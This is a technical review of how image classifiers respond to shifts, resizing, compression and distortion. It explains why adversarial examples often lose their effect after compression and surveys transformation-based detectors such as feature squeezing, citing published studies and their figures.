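Max-pooling, a common kind of layer, keeps the larger value of each pair, so it reduces the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 to 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves one place to the left and the first value wraps round to the end, the pairs change and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, which no longer shows the alternating pattern.

Each layer that discards positions reduces the number of shifts that leave the output unchanged. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the six networks, these layers together reduce resolution by a factor of 60 in each direction, so we can expect exact stability for only one shift in 3,600. Azulay and Weiss also trained simple classifiers on the output of intermediate layers. Fewer than 5% of labels changed when the classifier used an early layer, and the share rose with depth, as expected if discarding positions causes the instability.

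The other reason, according to Azulay and Weiss, is that networks learn to ignore small changes in position only for pictures that resemble the training set. They learn this from random crops, which show them the same picture in slightly different positions. Nearly all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the face. When Azulay and Weiss ranked test photographs by similarity to their ten nearest neighbours in the training set, the rate of label changes was close to zero for the most typical photographs and approached 30% for the least typical, even with ordinary crops. Atypical photographs probably also tend to be harder, which could account for part of this trend. One network's confidence predicted the instability of the others, but less well than similarity to the training set did.

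### Smoothing inside the network

Zhang's remedy was to smooth the values before discarding positions. In the example, the layer first takes the larger of every two neighbouring values without skipping any, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. It then replaces each value with a weighted average, giving the value itself a weight of ½ and each of its two neighbours ¼, and keeps every second result. This produces 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. The two outputs are much closer than without smoothing. Both also average 0.75, which matters because networks such as ResNet-50 average over positions near the end of the network.

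Zhang retrained several common networks with this change and measured how often they gave the same label to two random shifts of one photograph. Agreement rose from 89.20% to 91.31% for ResNet-50 and from 78.18% to 82.51% for the older AlexNet. Doubling the number of layers, from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, raised agreement by only 0.6 points. Although smoothing removes detail, ResNet-50's accuracy also rose, from 76.16% to 77.04%.

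Smoothing also helped with other changes. Zhang used ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C that turns each photograph into a short sequence of slightly altered frames, and counted how often the predicted label changed from one frame to the next. For ordinary ResNet-50, it changed 7.9% of the time on average and 11.3% when the frames differed in scale. Smoothing reduced these figures to 6.9% and 9.5%.

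Those gains are modest. In a revised version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks themselves and found that a one-pixel shift could still change about 15% of labels for small photographs in a frame, and up to 20% for atypical photographs with ordinary crops.

They explain why smoothing can't solve the problem completely. Suppose a layer responds to a feature at a single position. After smoothing and discarding every second position, the values might be 0, 4, 4, 0, or 1, 6, 1, 0 if the feature were one pixel further along. Both sets add up to 8, so their averages are the same. But networks also contain steps that set weak values to zero. If the next step removes everything below 5, the totals become 0 and 6.

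A network that never discards positions avoids these problems. Azulay and Weiss trained one on CIFAR-10. Its labels did not change under any shift, and its accuracy was about 80%, similar to that of a comparable ordinary network. Larger photographs would require too much computation.

### Newer architectures

Later designs achieve complete stability under narrower conditions. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes a way of choosing which positions to keep so that labels stay fully consistent under circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image return on the other. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) extends this to shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Turning a camera slightly doesn't produce a circular shift, because part of the scene disappears at one edge and something new comes into view at the other.

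Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this camera movement by scaling 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 256 pixels and moving a 224-pixel crop within them. Their networks included ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network; DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a huge collection of images; and open-CLIP, a public CLIP-type model. They also tested the networks' internal representations, the lists of numbers from which the label is computed. For each photograph, they used the representation to find the most similar of 1,300 images of the same class, then checked whether the shifted photograph matched the same image.

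| Network | Label kept after a random one-pixel shift (%) | Label kept after the worst one-pixel shift (%) | Same most similar image after a random one-pixel shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.50 | 86.45 | 75.96 |
| open-CLIP | 94.44 | 85.37 | 81.98 |
| DINOv2 | 97.60 | 93.45 | 84.77 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.92 | 94.35 | 86.33 |
| Alias-free network | 99.05 | 97.28 | 96.46 |

The best newer networks are more stable in this test. A random shift changes the label for slightly more than 2% of images with ConvNeXt-L or DINOv2, less than half the rate for ResNet-50. Training on a very large dataset isn't enough to make a network stable, since open-CLIP is no more stable than ResNet-50 by this measure. The networks' representations are much less stable than their labels, which could cause problems for programs that use the representations directly, for example to search for similar images.

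Shifman and Weiss removed most of the remaining changes by choosing a crop of each photograph before classifying it. A fixed rule scores every possible crop and selects the one with the highest score. Two slightly shifted versions of a photograph contain mostly the same crops, so the rule usually selects the same one from both. With DINOv2, the share of images that kept their label under the worst one-pixel shift rose from 93.45% to 98.78%, while accuracy fell from 84.11% to 82.43%.

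### Decoders, resizing routines and colour conversions

Pixel values can change even when nobody intends to transform an image. Engineers may train a classifier with one image library and run it with another, and the two can decode the same JPEG file into slightly different pixels. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) points out that the JPEG standard does not require decoders to agree bit for bit. Libraries differ more in how they resize images. According to *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021), Pillow consistently smooths images when it shrinks them, while TensorFlow 2.0 leaves smoothing off by default.

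*SysNoise* (2023) measures how such differences affect more than 20 networks. The researchers prepared the training images with one library, then tested each network with four decoders, eleven resizing methods, and a conversion from RGB to a video colour format and back. The table shows the loss of accuracy on ImageNet in percentage points.

| Network | Original accuracy (%) | Decoder, average | Resizing, average (largest) | Colour conversion | Everything combined |
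|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet, a network for tiny devices | 63.40 | 0.41 | 4.02 (9.31) | 0.20 | 9.97 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39 | 0.98 | 0.75 (1.69) | 0.09 | 3.95 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.43 | 0.29 | 0.45 (0.93) | 0.17 | 2.32 |
| Swin-Base, a vision transformer | 83.54 | 0.11 | 0.21 (1.27) | 0.97 | 3.59 |
| ViT-Base, a vision transformer | 84.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 (0.74) | 0.93 | 2.89 |

The last column also includes differences in how the hardware runs the network, such as lower numerical precision, so its figures do not reflect image handling alone. Within a family, larger networks generally lost less to decoding and resizing. The vision transformers were more sensitive to the colour conversion than the convolutional networks were. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist deliberate attacks, often increased these losses.

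Much of the loss seems to come from the mismatch between the resizing methods used in training and testing. A ResNet-50 trained on images resized with Pillow's bilinear method scored 76.6% on such images and 72.2% on images resized by copying the nearest pixel. When trained on nearest-pixel images instead, the network scored 76.0% on those and 74.9% on bilinear ones. Choosing the resizing method at random during training kept accuracy between 75.8% and 76.4% for all six methods tested.

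These figures come from simulating deployment by swapping software on a standard test set. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021), an earlier paper, did the same with three decoders and six resizing methods. *SysNoise* leaves tests on real-world systems to future work. It also reports only accuracy, which gives only a minimum for how many labels changed. ResNet-50 lost 0.98 points between decoders, so at least about 1% of its labels changed, and the true share may be several times higher.

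*A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) counts label changes by comparing the top class after a chain of resizing steps with the top class after a single direct resize, using common software libraries. The label can depend on the resizing path, though the paper does not claim that classifiers are exceptionally fragile to such differences.

*Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) describes an experiment in which several phones photographed the same objects under the same conditions. The predictions showed 14% to 17% instability overall, and more for some classes. Differences in compression could cause about 5% to 10% instability, and differences in how the phones process the raw picture could cause about 14%. The processor and operating system made very little difference. The causes overlap, so these percentages can't be added up. The experiment was controlled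 and didn't track phones in daily use, but it suggests that swapping libraries on a test set understates the variation that a classifier encounters in practice.

### Confidence apart from correctness

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its share of correct answers. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. The experimenter sorts the N answers into groups B_s with similar confidence and computes

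ECE = Σ_s (|B_s| / N) × |acc(B_s) − conf(B_s)|

where |B_s| is the number of answers in a group, acc is the share of them that are correct and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 80 are correct, and 100 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 60 are correct. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the error is 0.05.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured the calibration error of a ResNet-50 on 80 distorted versions of the ImageNet test images, covering 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. The calibration error was above 0.102 on half of the 80 versions and above 0.164 on a quarter of them.

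A common correction is to adjust the softmax temperature until confidence matches accuracy on undistorted images. This lowered the median error to 0.072 but worked less well as the distortion grew stronger, so a classifier that is well calibrated on clean photographs may not be on compressed or blurred ones. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks gave a much lower median error of 0.032.

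Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, repeated the test with newer networks and 19 kinds of distortion. ResNet, the Swin Transformer and the original Vision Transformer followed the earlier pattern, becoming more overconfident as the distortion increased. The more recent ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA were underconfident on clean photographs, where ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.094. Calibration error for these three networks shrank under distortion.

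This improvement is less reassuring than it sounds because the newer networks started out underconfident. Distortion generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six kinds of network, and in the newer ones this happened to offset the underconfidence, even though their accuracy fell. Correcting the temperature on clean images removed this offset and, at the two highest distortion strengths, left EVA with a larger calibration error than it had without the correction.

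A classifier can become both less confident and more overconfident, as when its accuracy falls from 76% to 56% while its average confidence falls from 78% to 68%. Like accuracy, calibration describes groups of answers, so it can miss changes to single images. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a program accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8. Before the change, the classifier gives the correct class 0.9 for one image and 0.6 for another image of the same class. Afterwards, it gives the correct class 0.6 for the first image and 0.2 for the second, where it chooses a wrong class with a confidence of 0.8. The program therefore rejects the correct answer and accepts the wrong one.

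If the image that started at 0.9 is now at 0.6, the program no longer accepts a correct answer. If it is instead at 0.2, the program has gone from accepting a correct answer to accepting a wrong one. Accuracy, average confidence and the number of label changes are the same in both cases.

High confidence after a transformation does not prove that a classifier tolerates it. If the classifier moves from "cat" at 0.92 to "dog" at 0.92, its confidence is unchanged even though its answer is different. Correct answers tend to shift less than wrong ones, though not always, and some detectors rely on this tendency.

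A classifier's reaction to distortion provides some information that its original confidence does not. Wei and colleagues wanted to predict which photographs a classifier would get wrong after someone displayed or printed them and photographed the result. They considered only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly at first, and ranked them by the average probability it gave the correct class under artificial distortions. Across 44 classifiers, the riskiest 20% contained 67% of the failures for mild screen recaptures and 45% for mild print recaptures, compared with 58% and 36% when ranked by original confidence. The method requires the correct labels, and "mild" covers any condition in which average accuracy was at least 40%.

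### The share of images that keep their answer

When ordinary crops were shifted by one pixel, 86% to 95% of images kept their label in Azulay and Weiss's tests, and 94% to 99% did for the networks in Shifman and Weiss's table. In Zhang's sequences of slightly rescaled frames, an ordinary ResNet-50 gave consecutive frames the same label about 89% of the time. A fair guess is that around 90% of benign photographs keep their label under mild changes, with somewhat higher rates for newer networks and much lower rates for small or unusually framed objects.

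It is a guess because none of these three papers counted label changes after grayscale conversion or JPEG compression at a stated quality. For larger changes to the images, accuracy gives only the minimum share of labels that changed. That minimum is about one in twenty in the grayscale tests by Geirhos and colleagues, and more than one in nine when Touvron and colleagues reduced the test images from 224 to 128 pixels.

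Less is known about confidence. Azulay and Weiss found that it moved by 3 to 6 points on average, but they measured this for one-pixel shifts of ordinary crops. An average doesn't show how many images kept both their label and a confidence within, for example, ten points of the original, and neither Zhang nor Shifman and Weiss report that share.

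## Studies of why benign images keep their label and adversarial ones often lose it

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why benign images usually keep their label. The first is that most training photographs have already been compressed and resized. The second is that the information identifying an object is spread over many pixels and several scales of detail. The third is that a correctly classified image tends to lie far from every other class in most directions. These explanations overlap, and some are better supported than others.

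### What the training photographs have been through

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) point out that nearly every dataset used to train image classifiers consists of JPEG files. Engineers also crop and resize the photographs, and often vary their colours at random. OverFeat, the network in this study, was trained on photographs scaled to 256 pixels on the shorter side, then randomly cropped to 221 by 221 pixels. A moderately compressed or resized photograph therefore resembles many that a network has learned to label.

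Dziugaite and colleagues describe JPEG images as a small part of the space of all possible images. If a network has been trained only on images from this region, there is no reason to expect it to classify others sensibly. In their account, an attacker's changes move an image out of the region, and compression might move it back. This account is only approximate, because most images that enter a network are no longer JPEG images in the strict sense. Saving a JPEG image again with the same rounding steps and the same blocks changes almost nothing, but resizing or cropping shifts the pixels off the original blocks. Recompressing benign images at quality 75 lowered OverFeat's average probability for its original top class, with the smallest drop for the images it had labelled most confidently.

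*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) gives better evidence that training data matter. The researchers searched for the smallest change to each test image that altered its label, using only patterns of a given fineness. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, weak coarse patterns were enough, but fine patterns had to be much stronger. The researchers then swapped the coarse and fine patterns in every training image and trained a new network. Its sensitivities largely swapped too, so the network's design alone can't explain them.

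On CIFAR-10, networks were about equally sensitive to coarse and fine patterns. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the fine patterns from the training images, the resulting network was much less sensitive to them. The same happened when they trained a network on the ordinary images and then briefly on the filtered ones.

These experiments show that networks learn to ignore detail that carries no information in their training images. Ordinary training on JPEG files plausibly has a similar effect, but this is harder to prove. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, a 2022 thesis on the same idea, explains that nobody knows exactly which features separate the classes in real photographs, so researchers can only test for a causal link by manipulating the data.

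Exposure to transformed images during training can't be the whole explanation. Most ImageNet photographs are in colour, yet most networks lose little accuracy on gray ones. Bahat and colleagues detect errors using the difference in stability between right and wrong answers, and training with mirrored images did not remove that difference.

### Evidence at many scales of detail

A classifier that relied on a single fine pattern would fail whenever compression removed that pattern. Subramanian and colleagues used critical-band masking, a method from hearing research, to find the scales of detail that networks and people rely on. The experimenter adds noise at one scale and measures how much it harms recognition. If a little noise does a lot of harm, the network or person must have been relying on that scale.

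The scale is measured in cycles per image, the number of times a pattern of light and dark stripes repeats across the image. In an image 224 pixels wide, the finest possible stripes make 112 cycles, and stripes that repeat every 8 pixels make 28. The experiment used seven bands of noise, centred on 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles. Each band was one octave wide, so its upper limit was twice its lower limit. The experiment tested four strengths of noise in each band and one condition without noise, for a total of 29 conditions.

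The 76 networks that had coped with gray, low-contrast photographs and fourteen people, who had no time limit, all classified 1,100 such photographs. For each of the seven noise bands, Subramanian and colleagues found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results. The width of the curve shows the range of detail to which the person or network is sensitive.

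The width was 1.0 octave for people. Among networks, it ranged from 2.3 octaves for ViT-B, a vision transformer, to almost 6 for a ResNet-50 trained against adversarial examples. Noise too coarse or too fine to affect human recognition can therefore still lower a network's accuracy.

These bands correspond to JPEG coefficients. In a 224-pixel image, a coefficient with horizontal index u measures a pattern of 14u cycles, so u = 2 means 28 cycles and u = 7 means 98. Moderate compression mostly removes weak patterns with high indices. Shrinking the image to 112 pixels removes everything finer than 56 cycles. A network that also uses coarser patterns would still have some evidence left, but less if the object covers few pixels.

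The experiment shows that networks are sensitive to detail at a wide range of scales. It does not show that this range protects them from compression, because adding noise to a band is different from removing it. Noise may disrupt a network even at a scale the network doesn't need, in which case a wide range is only a weakness. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that adding noise and removing bands give different results in people.

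They also suggest that narrowing the range might make networks more robust. Their attack data do not clearly support this because, among the adversarially trained networks, those with wider ranges resisted attacks better.

### The distance to the decision boundary

To a classifier, an image is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score. How far an image can move before its label changes depends heavily on the direction, and the simplest case to calculate is a linear classifier with two classes. It computes the score

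f(x) = w·x + b

where x is the list of d pixel values, w is a list of d weights, and b is a constant. The label is "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The quickest way to change the score is to move along w, so the shortest distance to the boundary is

r = |f(x)| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Now take a random direction v of length 1, at an angle θ to w. Moving a distance t along v changes the score by t‖w‖ cos θ. The image therefore reaches the boundary, going one way or the other along this line, at

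t = |f(x)| / (‖w‖ |cos θ|) = r / |cos θ|

The number cos θ is the component of v that points along w. The squares of the d components of v add up to 1, and no direction is favoured, so each square is 1/d on average. A typical value of |cos θ| is therefore about 1/√d, which gives

t ≈ √d × r

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. A random change typically has to be about 388 times as large as the best-aimed one to reach the boundary. About one in twenty random directions reaches it in less than half that distance.

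Suppose r is 20 on the 0 to 255 scale. A well-aimed change of this length, spread evenly over the image, alters each pixel value by only 20/388, or about 0.05. A random change would have to alter each value by about 20 levels, which is easy to see. So an image can be very close to the boundary in one direction and still keep its label after a large random change.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to nonlinear classifiers, provided that the boundaries between neighbouring classes are nearly flat close to the image. They tested it by choosing m random directions and searching for the smallest change combining them that altered the label. The predicted size of this change is √(d/m) times that of the smallest change in any direction that alters the label. For two networks on ImageNet, the measured sizes were on average within 4%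 of the prediction.

The smallest m in those measurements was a hundredth of d, for which the predicted factor is only 10. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the factor of about 400 for a single random direction with only one sample image. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, added fully random noise to 200 ImageNet photographs. Their formula predicted well the strength at which 1.5% of the noisy copies changed label for VGG-19.

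Their analysis also shows that an attacker's advantage over random noise depends on how many pixels the evidence is spread over. Suppose both can change every pixel value by up to the same amount. The attacker can make all the changes push the score in the same direction, while random changes mostly cancel. If a linear classifier gives equal weight to k pixel values and ignores the rest, the attacker's advantage is roughly √k. If it uses only one value, there is nothing to cancel and the advantage disappears.

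Franceschi and colleagues used the formula to predict how much bit-depth reduction a network can tolerate. With a constant they had fitted on handwritten digits, the formula gives a largest safe rounding step for a 224-pixel image of about 315 times the smallest uniform change an attacker needs. If the attacker has to change each value by 0.1 levels, the safe step is about 32 levels, which leaves about eight levels per colour, or 3 bits.

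The prediction was close to the measured limit on 8,000 ImageNet photographs, most of which kept their label when reduced to around 3 bits. However, the experiment used dithering, which scatters rounding errors and makes them more like the random noise in the theory, so plain rounding might change more labels.

### Errors that follow edges and texture

The argument is weaker for compression and resizing, because their errors do not point in random directions. JPEG changes a block of clear sky very little but may remove a lot of detail from a block that contains fur or a sharp edge. Resizing also mostly changes pixels near edges. Networks use edges and texture to recognise objects, so these errors could reduce accuracy more than random errors of the same size. They could also reduce it less, if they mostly affect detail that the network does not use.

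Franceschi and colleagues give a formula for uneven noise that covers both possibilities. If the errors are confined to a quarter of all directions, and those directions contain a quarter of the squared length of the classifier's weights, the factor is still 388. It falls to about 204 if the weights' share is 90% and rises to about 1,940 if it is 1%.

For JPEG, the true factor is probably on the high side, because compression mainly removes fine patterns, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that ImageNet networks are least sensitive to those. Blur and shrinking also remove somewhat coarser patterns, which would fit Dodge and Karam's finding that networks tolerate blur much less well than JPEG compression. However, none of these papers measured the direction of actual compression errors relative to the decision boundary.

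Franceschi and colleagues tested one kind of noise that depends on the image, adding it only to nearly white pixels in 30,000 photographs. The amount VGG-19 tolerated was mostly between half and twice the predicted amount, and sometimes higher in pictures with a lot of white. This is encouraging, but the noise had random values at each white pixel, whereas compression errors depend on the pattern they replace.

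Fawzi and colleagues found that a change can alter a classifier's label even if it is almost entirely random. The worst combination of a random 1% of all directions needs to be only ten times as large as the best-aimed attack, and may still be invisible. They also changed a network's label for a photograph by adding faint, carefully weighted copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". Compression does not search for the worst combination, but a change that isn't aimed at particular pixels can still alter the label of a high-dimensional image.

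### How rounding and averaging undo an attack

An attack makes many tiny changes that all push the score the same way. Suppose a benign image has a score of 10 and the attacker lowers it by 11, to −1, which changes the label. If compression removes a fifth of the attack's effect, or 2.2, the score rises to 1.2 and the original label returns. If a stronger attack lowers the score by 30, to −20, removing a fifth of its effect only raises the score to −14. An attacker who looks for the smallest successful change stops just across the boundary, so a small loss of effect can undo the attack.

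Resizing and compression can easily erase small pixel changes. If an attack changes four neighbouring pixels by +1, −1, −1 and +1, halving the image's size averages the changes to zero. In JPEG compression, if the attack moves a coefficient from 20 to 22 and the rounding step is 16, both values become 16. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) concludes that compression restores accuracy after FGSM and BIM attacks mainly because it removes fine detail.

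Dziugaite and colleagues measured how the effect of JPEG compression on adversarial images depends on the strength of the attack. They applied FGSM to the ImageNet validation photographs and then compressed the resulting images at JPEG quality 75. The OverFeat classifier's accuracy on the unaltered photographs was 58%.

| Change to each pixel value, in levels | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy after attack and JPEG | Share of the loss recovered |
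|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

In one case, OverFeat labelled a photograph of a lizard "agama" with a probability of 0.99. A one-level attack changed the label to "rock crab" at 0.93, and compression restored "agama" at 0.96. Compression undid little of the effect of the ten-level attack, though even that attack was barely visible to an untrained eye.

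Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would work as well. They took the error that JPEG compression introduced into each attacked image, shuffled it among the pixels, and added it back to the image. For the one-level attack, accuracy fell to 7% instead of recovering. The structure of the compression error therefore matters, and a random disturbance of the same size isn't enough to move images back across the boundary. They concluded that they did not yet understand why compression reverses small attacks.

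*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) supports part of the explanation, though it studies images altered to disrupt the training of an image generator. Before compression, most of the changes clustered around two values. After JPEG compression at quality 25, the remaining differences from the clean images had a single bell-shaped distribution, as if random errors had replaced the optimised pattern. The study does not show how a classifier would respond to the compressed images.

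### How many adversarial examples lose their effect

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) defined the destruction rate as the share of adversarial images that a transformation returns to the correct label, counting only images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. They tested Inception v3, a convolutional network, with FGSM, BIM, and a variant of BIM that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

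In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with adversarial changes of up to 16 levels per pixel value, altering the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM examples and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative attacks. FGSM examples survived most often, and no transformation undid every attack. Dziugaite and colleagues note that this agrees with their finding that JPEG does little against larger FGSM changes.

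Kurakin and colleagues also printed adversarial images on paper and photographed them with a phone, which combines several transformations. Each test used 102 images, chosen either at random or because the network had labelled the original correctly and the attacked version wrongly, with a confidence of at least 0.8.

| Attack | Largest change per pixel value | Undone, random images | Undone, confident predictions |
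|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| FGSM | 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| BIM | 16 | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| BIM | 2 | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| Least-likely class | 16 | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Least-likely class | 2 | 82.1% | 93.1% |

Smaller changes were easier to undo, as expected. Confident examples were harder to undo for FGSM, which fits the idea that they lie further across the boundary, but easier to undo for the iterative attacks. The samples are small, but the pattern holds for both attacks at both strengths shown.

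An adversarial example can therefore be fragile even when the classifier is confident in its label. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks reach high confidence by coordinating subtle changes across many pixels, and that photographing the image destroys this coordination. A linear classifier can't reproduce this, since its score depends only on how far an image has moved along the weight vector w. The confident examples probably sit in small pockets where the boundary curves around them, but the experiment did not map the boundary.

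*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) provides some indirect support for the idea that ordinary adversarial examples sit in small regions of misclassified images. Examples designed to survive random noise also survived rotation, blur and JPEG compression better than ordinary ones did, even though the attack was not designed for those transformations. If the regions are small, many different changes would move an ordinary example out, and an example in a larger region would resist all of them.

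The destruction rate leaves out changes from one wrong label to another, so it understates how many labels change.

### Attacks that survive compression, and attacks made after it

More recent work shows fragility depends on how the attacker designs the change. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) describes a way to alter personal photographs so that others cannot easily use them to train a deepfake generator. The method places the changes in coarse and medium patterns instead of fine ones, and their structure survived JPEG compression at quality 75 and 50. The explanation based on lost detail predicts this result, though the evidence again comes from a generator and not a classifier.

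*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tests attacks on programs meant to detect AI-made images. JPEG compression at quality 90 weakened the attacks slightly, but stronger compression harmed the programs more than it helped them. Most of the attacks still worked after compression or blur.

Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*. They argue that compressing a benign image brings it closer to the decision boundary, and they attack images after compression instead of before. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, FGSM reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.4% on uncompressed images and 8.5% on compressed ones, with similar visible distortion.

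Some of that difference may come from compression itself, since the second figure also counts images that the network would have misclassified without any attack. Evans and colleagues also present their mathematical result as a maximum distance to the boundary, but a limit on how quickly the scores can change guarantees only a minimum distance. Their plots of the area around individual images do show the region with the correct label shrinking.

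Their account is compatible with the earlier results. Compression can undo an attack already in an image, and it can also make a benign image easier to attack afterwards. An image can keep its label and still move closer to the boundary, and the drop in OverFeat's confidence after recompression suggests that this often happens.

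## Detectors tested on attacks made without knowledge of them

Compression and resizing undo many attacks but leave most benign labels unchanged. A program can therefore look for attacks by transforming every image it receives and checking how far the classifier's output moves. Such a detector needs no correct labels and does not alter the classifier. Most versions follow the same steps:

1. Classify the image and keep the full list of output probabilities.
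2. Transform the image, for example by compressing it, or by shrinking it and enlarging it again.
3. Classify the transformed copy.
4. Compute the prediction shift between the two outputs.
5. Flag the image as adversarial if the shift exceeds a threshold chosen in advance.

For example, a detector might flag a picture if compressing it shifts the classifier's output by more than 1.2 in L1 distance. A picture of a cat would pass with a shift of 0.12, but the detector would flag it if the shift were 1.50 and the label changed to "dog".

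Xu and colleagues state two conditions that the procedure depends on. The transformation must barely change the classifier's output on benign images, and it must undo the attack on adversarial images, so that the output on those changes a lot. It is hard to satisfy both conditions fully, because very mild compression leaves the output almost unchanged on both kinds of image, and very strong compression changes it on both.

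A detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial examples it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of benign images it flags. A lower threshold raises both. The AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random adversarial image has a larger shift than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The attacker in these tests knows the classifier but not the detector. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues call this a zero-knowledge adversary in their 2021 review, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*. An attacker who knows about the detector can also try to keep the shift small, which makes the test harder.

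### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues' method, feature squeezing, uses bit-depth reduction and two kinds of smoothing. Median smoothing replaces each pixel value with the middle value in a small window. If a 2-by-2 window contains the values 119, 120, 122 and 255, the program takes the larger of the two middle values, 122, and the stray white pixel disappears. Non-local smoothing averages similar patches from a wider area, which reduces noise but preserves edges.

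The table gives their results for MobileNet on ImageNet. The detection rates are averages over nine attacks.

| Transformation | Accuracy on benign images (%) | Threshold (L1, from 0 to 2) | Detection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | – | – |
| 5 bits per colour | 69.4 | 0.35 | 60.6 |
| 4 bits per colour | 68.0 | 0.80 | 66.4 |
| Median smoothing, 2 × 2 | 65.4 | 1.15 | 81.6 |
| Median smoothing, 3 × 3 | 62.1 | 1.66 | 74.9 |
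| Non-local smoothing | 65.4 | 1.04 | 74.7 |
| 5 bits, 2 × 2 median and non-local combined | – | 1.21 | 85.9 |

The 69.7% accuracy is slightly higher than the 68.36% that Xu and colleagues report elsewhere for the same network, perhaps because they used fewer images here. The losses in the second column only indicate how well the first condition holds. They do not affect users of the detector, because the program still reports the label of the original image. For the second condition, Xu and colleagues measured accuracy on the attacked images. It rose from 2.8% without squeezing to 52.1% at 4 bits and 68.1% with 2 by 2 median smoothing.

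They set each threshold so that at most 5% of a training set of benign images exceeded it, so the thresholds also indicate how much benign outputs move. At 4 bits, accuracy falls by less than two points, but the output for about one benign image in twenty shifts by 0.80 or more, out of a possible 2. At 1 bit, the threshold had to be 1.99, and the detector caught only 8% of the attacks. After moderate squeezing, the outputs for most benign images barely move, but a minority move a great deal.

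The best detector for ImageNet applied three transformations and used the largest of the three shifts. Different attacks are sensitive to different transformations. For example, rounding the pixel values does little against an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, but median smoothing removes such pixels. The drawback is that the detector can wrongly flag a benign image if just one of the three transformations causes a large shift.

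| Images | Detection rate (%) | False alarm rate (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2 | 4.0 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5 | 4.9 | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 85.9 | 8.3 | 0.942 |

Xu and colleagues summarise the false alarm rates as around 5%, but the rate on ImageNet was 8.3%. They set the threshold on one half of their images and measured the rate on the other. Each half had only about 450 benign images, too few to set a 5% limit precisely. Detection also depends strongly on the threshold. When they adjusted it on CIFAR-10 to lower the false alarm rate to 1.28%, the detector caught only 62% of the successful attacks.

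The average of 85.9% also depends on the choice of attacks. Six of the nine were versions of Carlini-Wagner, and the detector caught 92% to 100% of those. It caught 79% of the examples from DeepFool, which estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies and steps just across it. It caught 64% of the examples from BIM and 43% of those from FGSM. If the six Carlini-Wagner versions counted as one attack, the average would be about 71%.

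### Comparing an image with its mirror image

Bahat and colleagues needed only one transformation, a horizontal flip, which mirrors the picture. A flip discards no detail, but it moves the attacker's carefully placed changes to the other side of the picture and reverses their pattern. The detector computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the classifier's outputs for the original and flipped pictures.

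The main test of the detector used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and Inception-ResNet-V2, a large convolutional network. The AUROC was close to 1 for both targeted and untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks. In a smaller test with targeted attacks, a threshold that gave 1% false alarms missed 2% of the adversarial examples. Small changes of scale worked about as well as flips. For untargeted attacks on two CIFAR-10 classifiers and the ImageNet one, flips gave an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, and enlarging the image by 5% gave 0.93 to 0.97.

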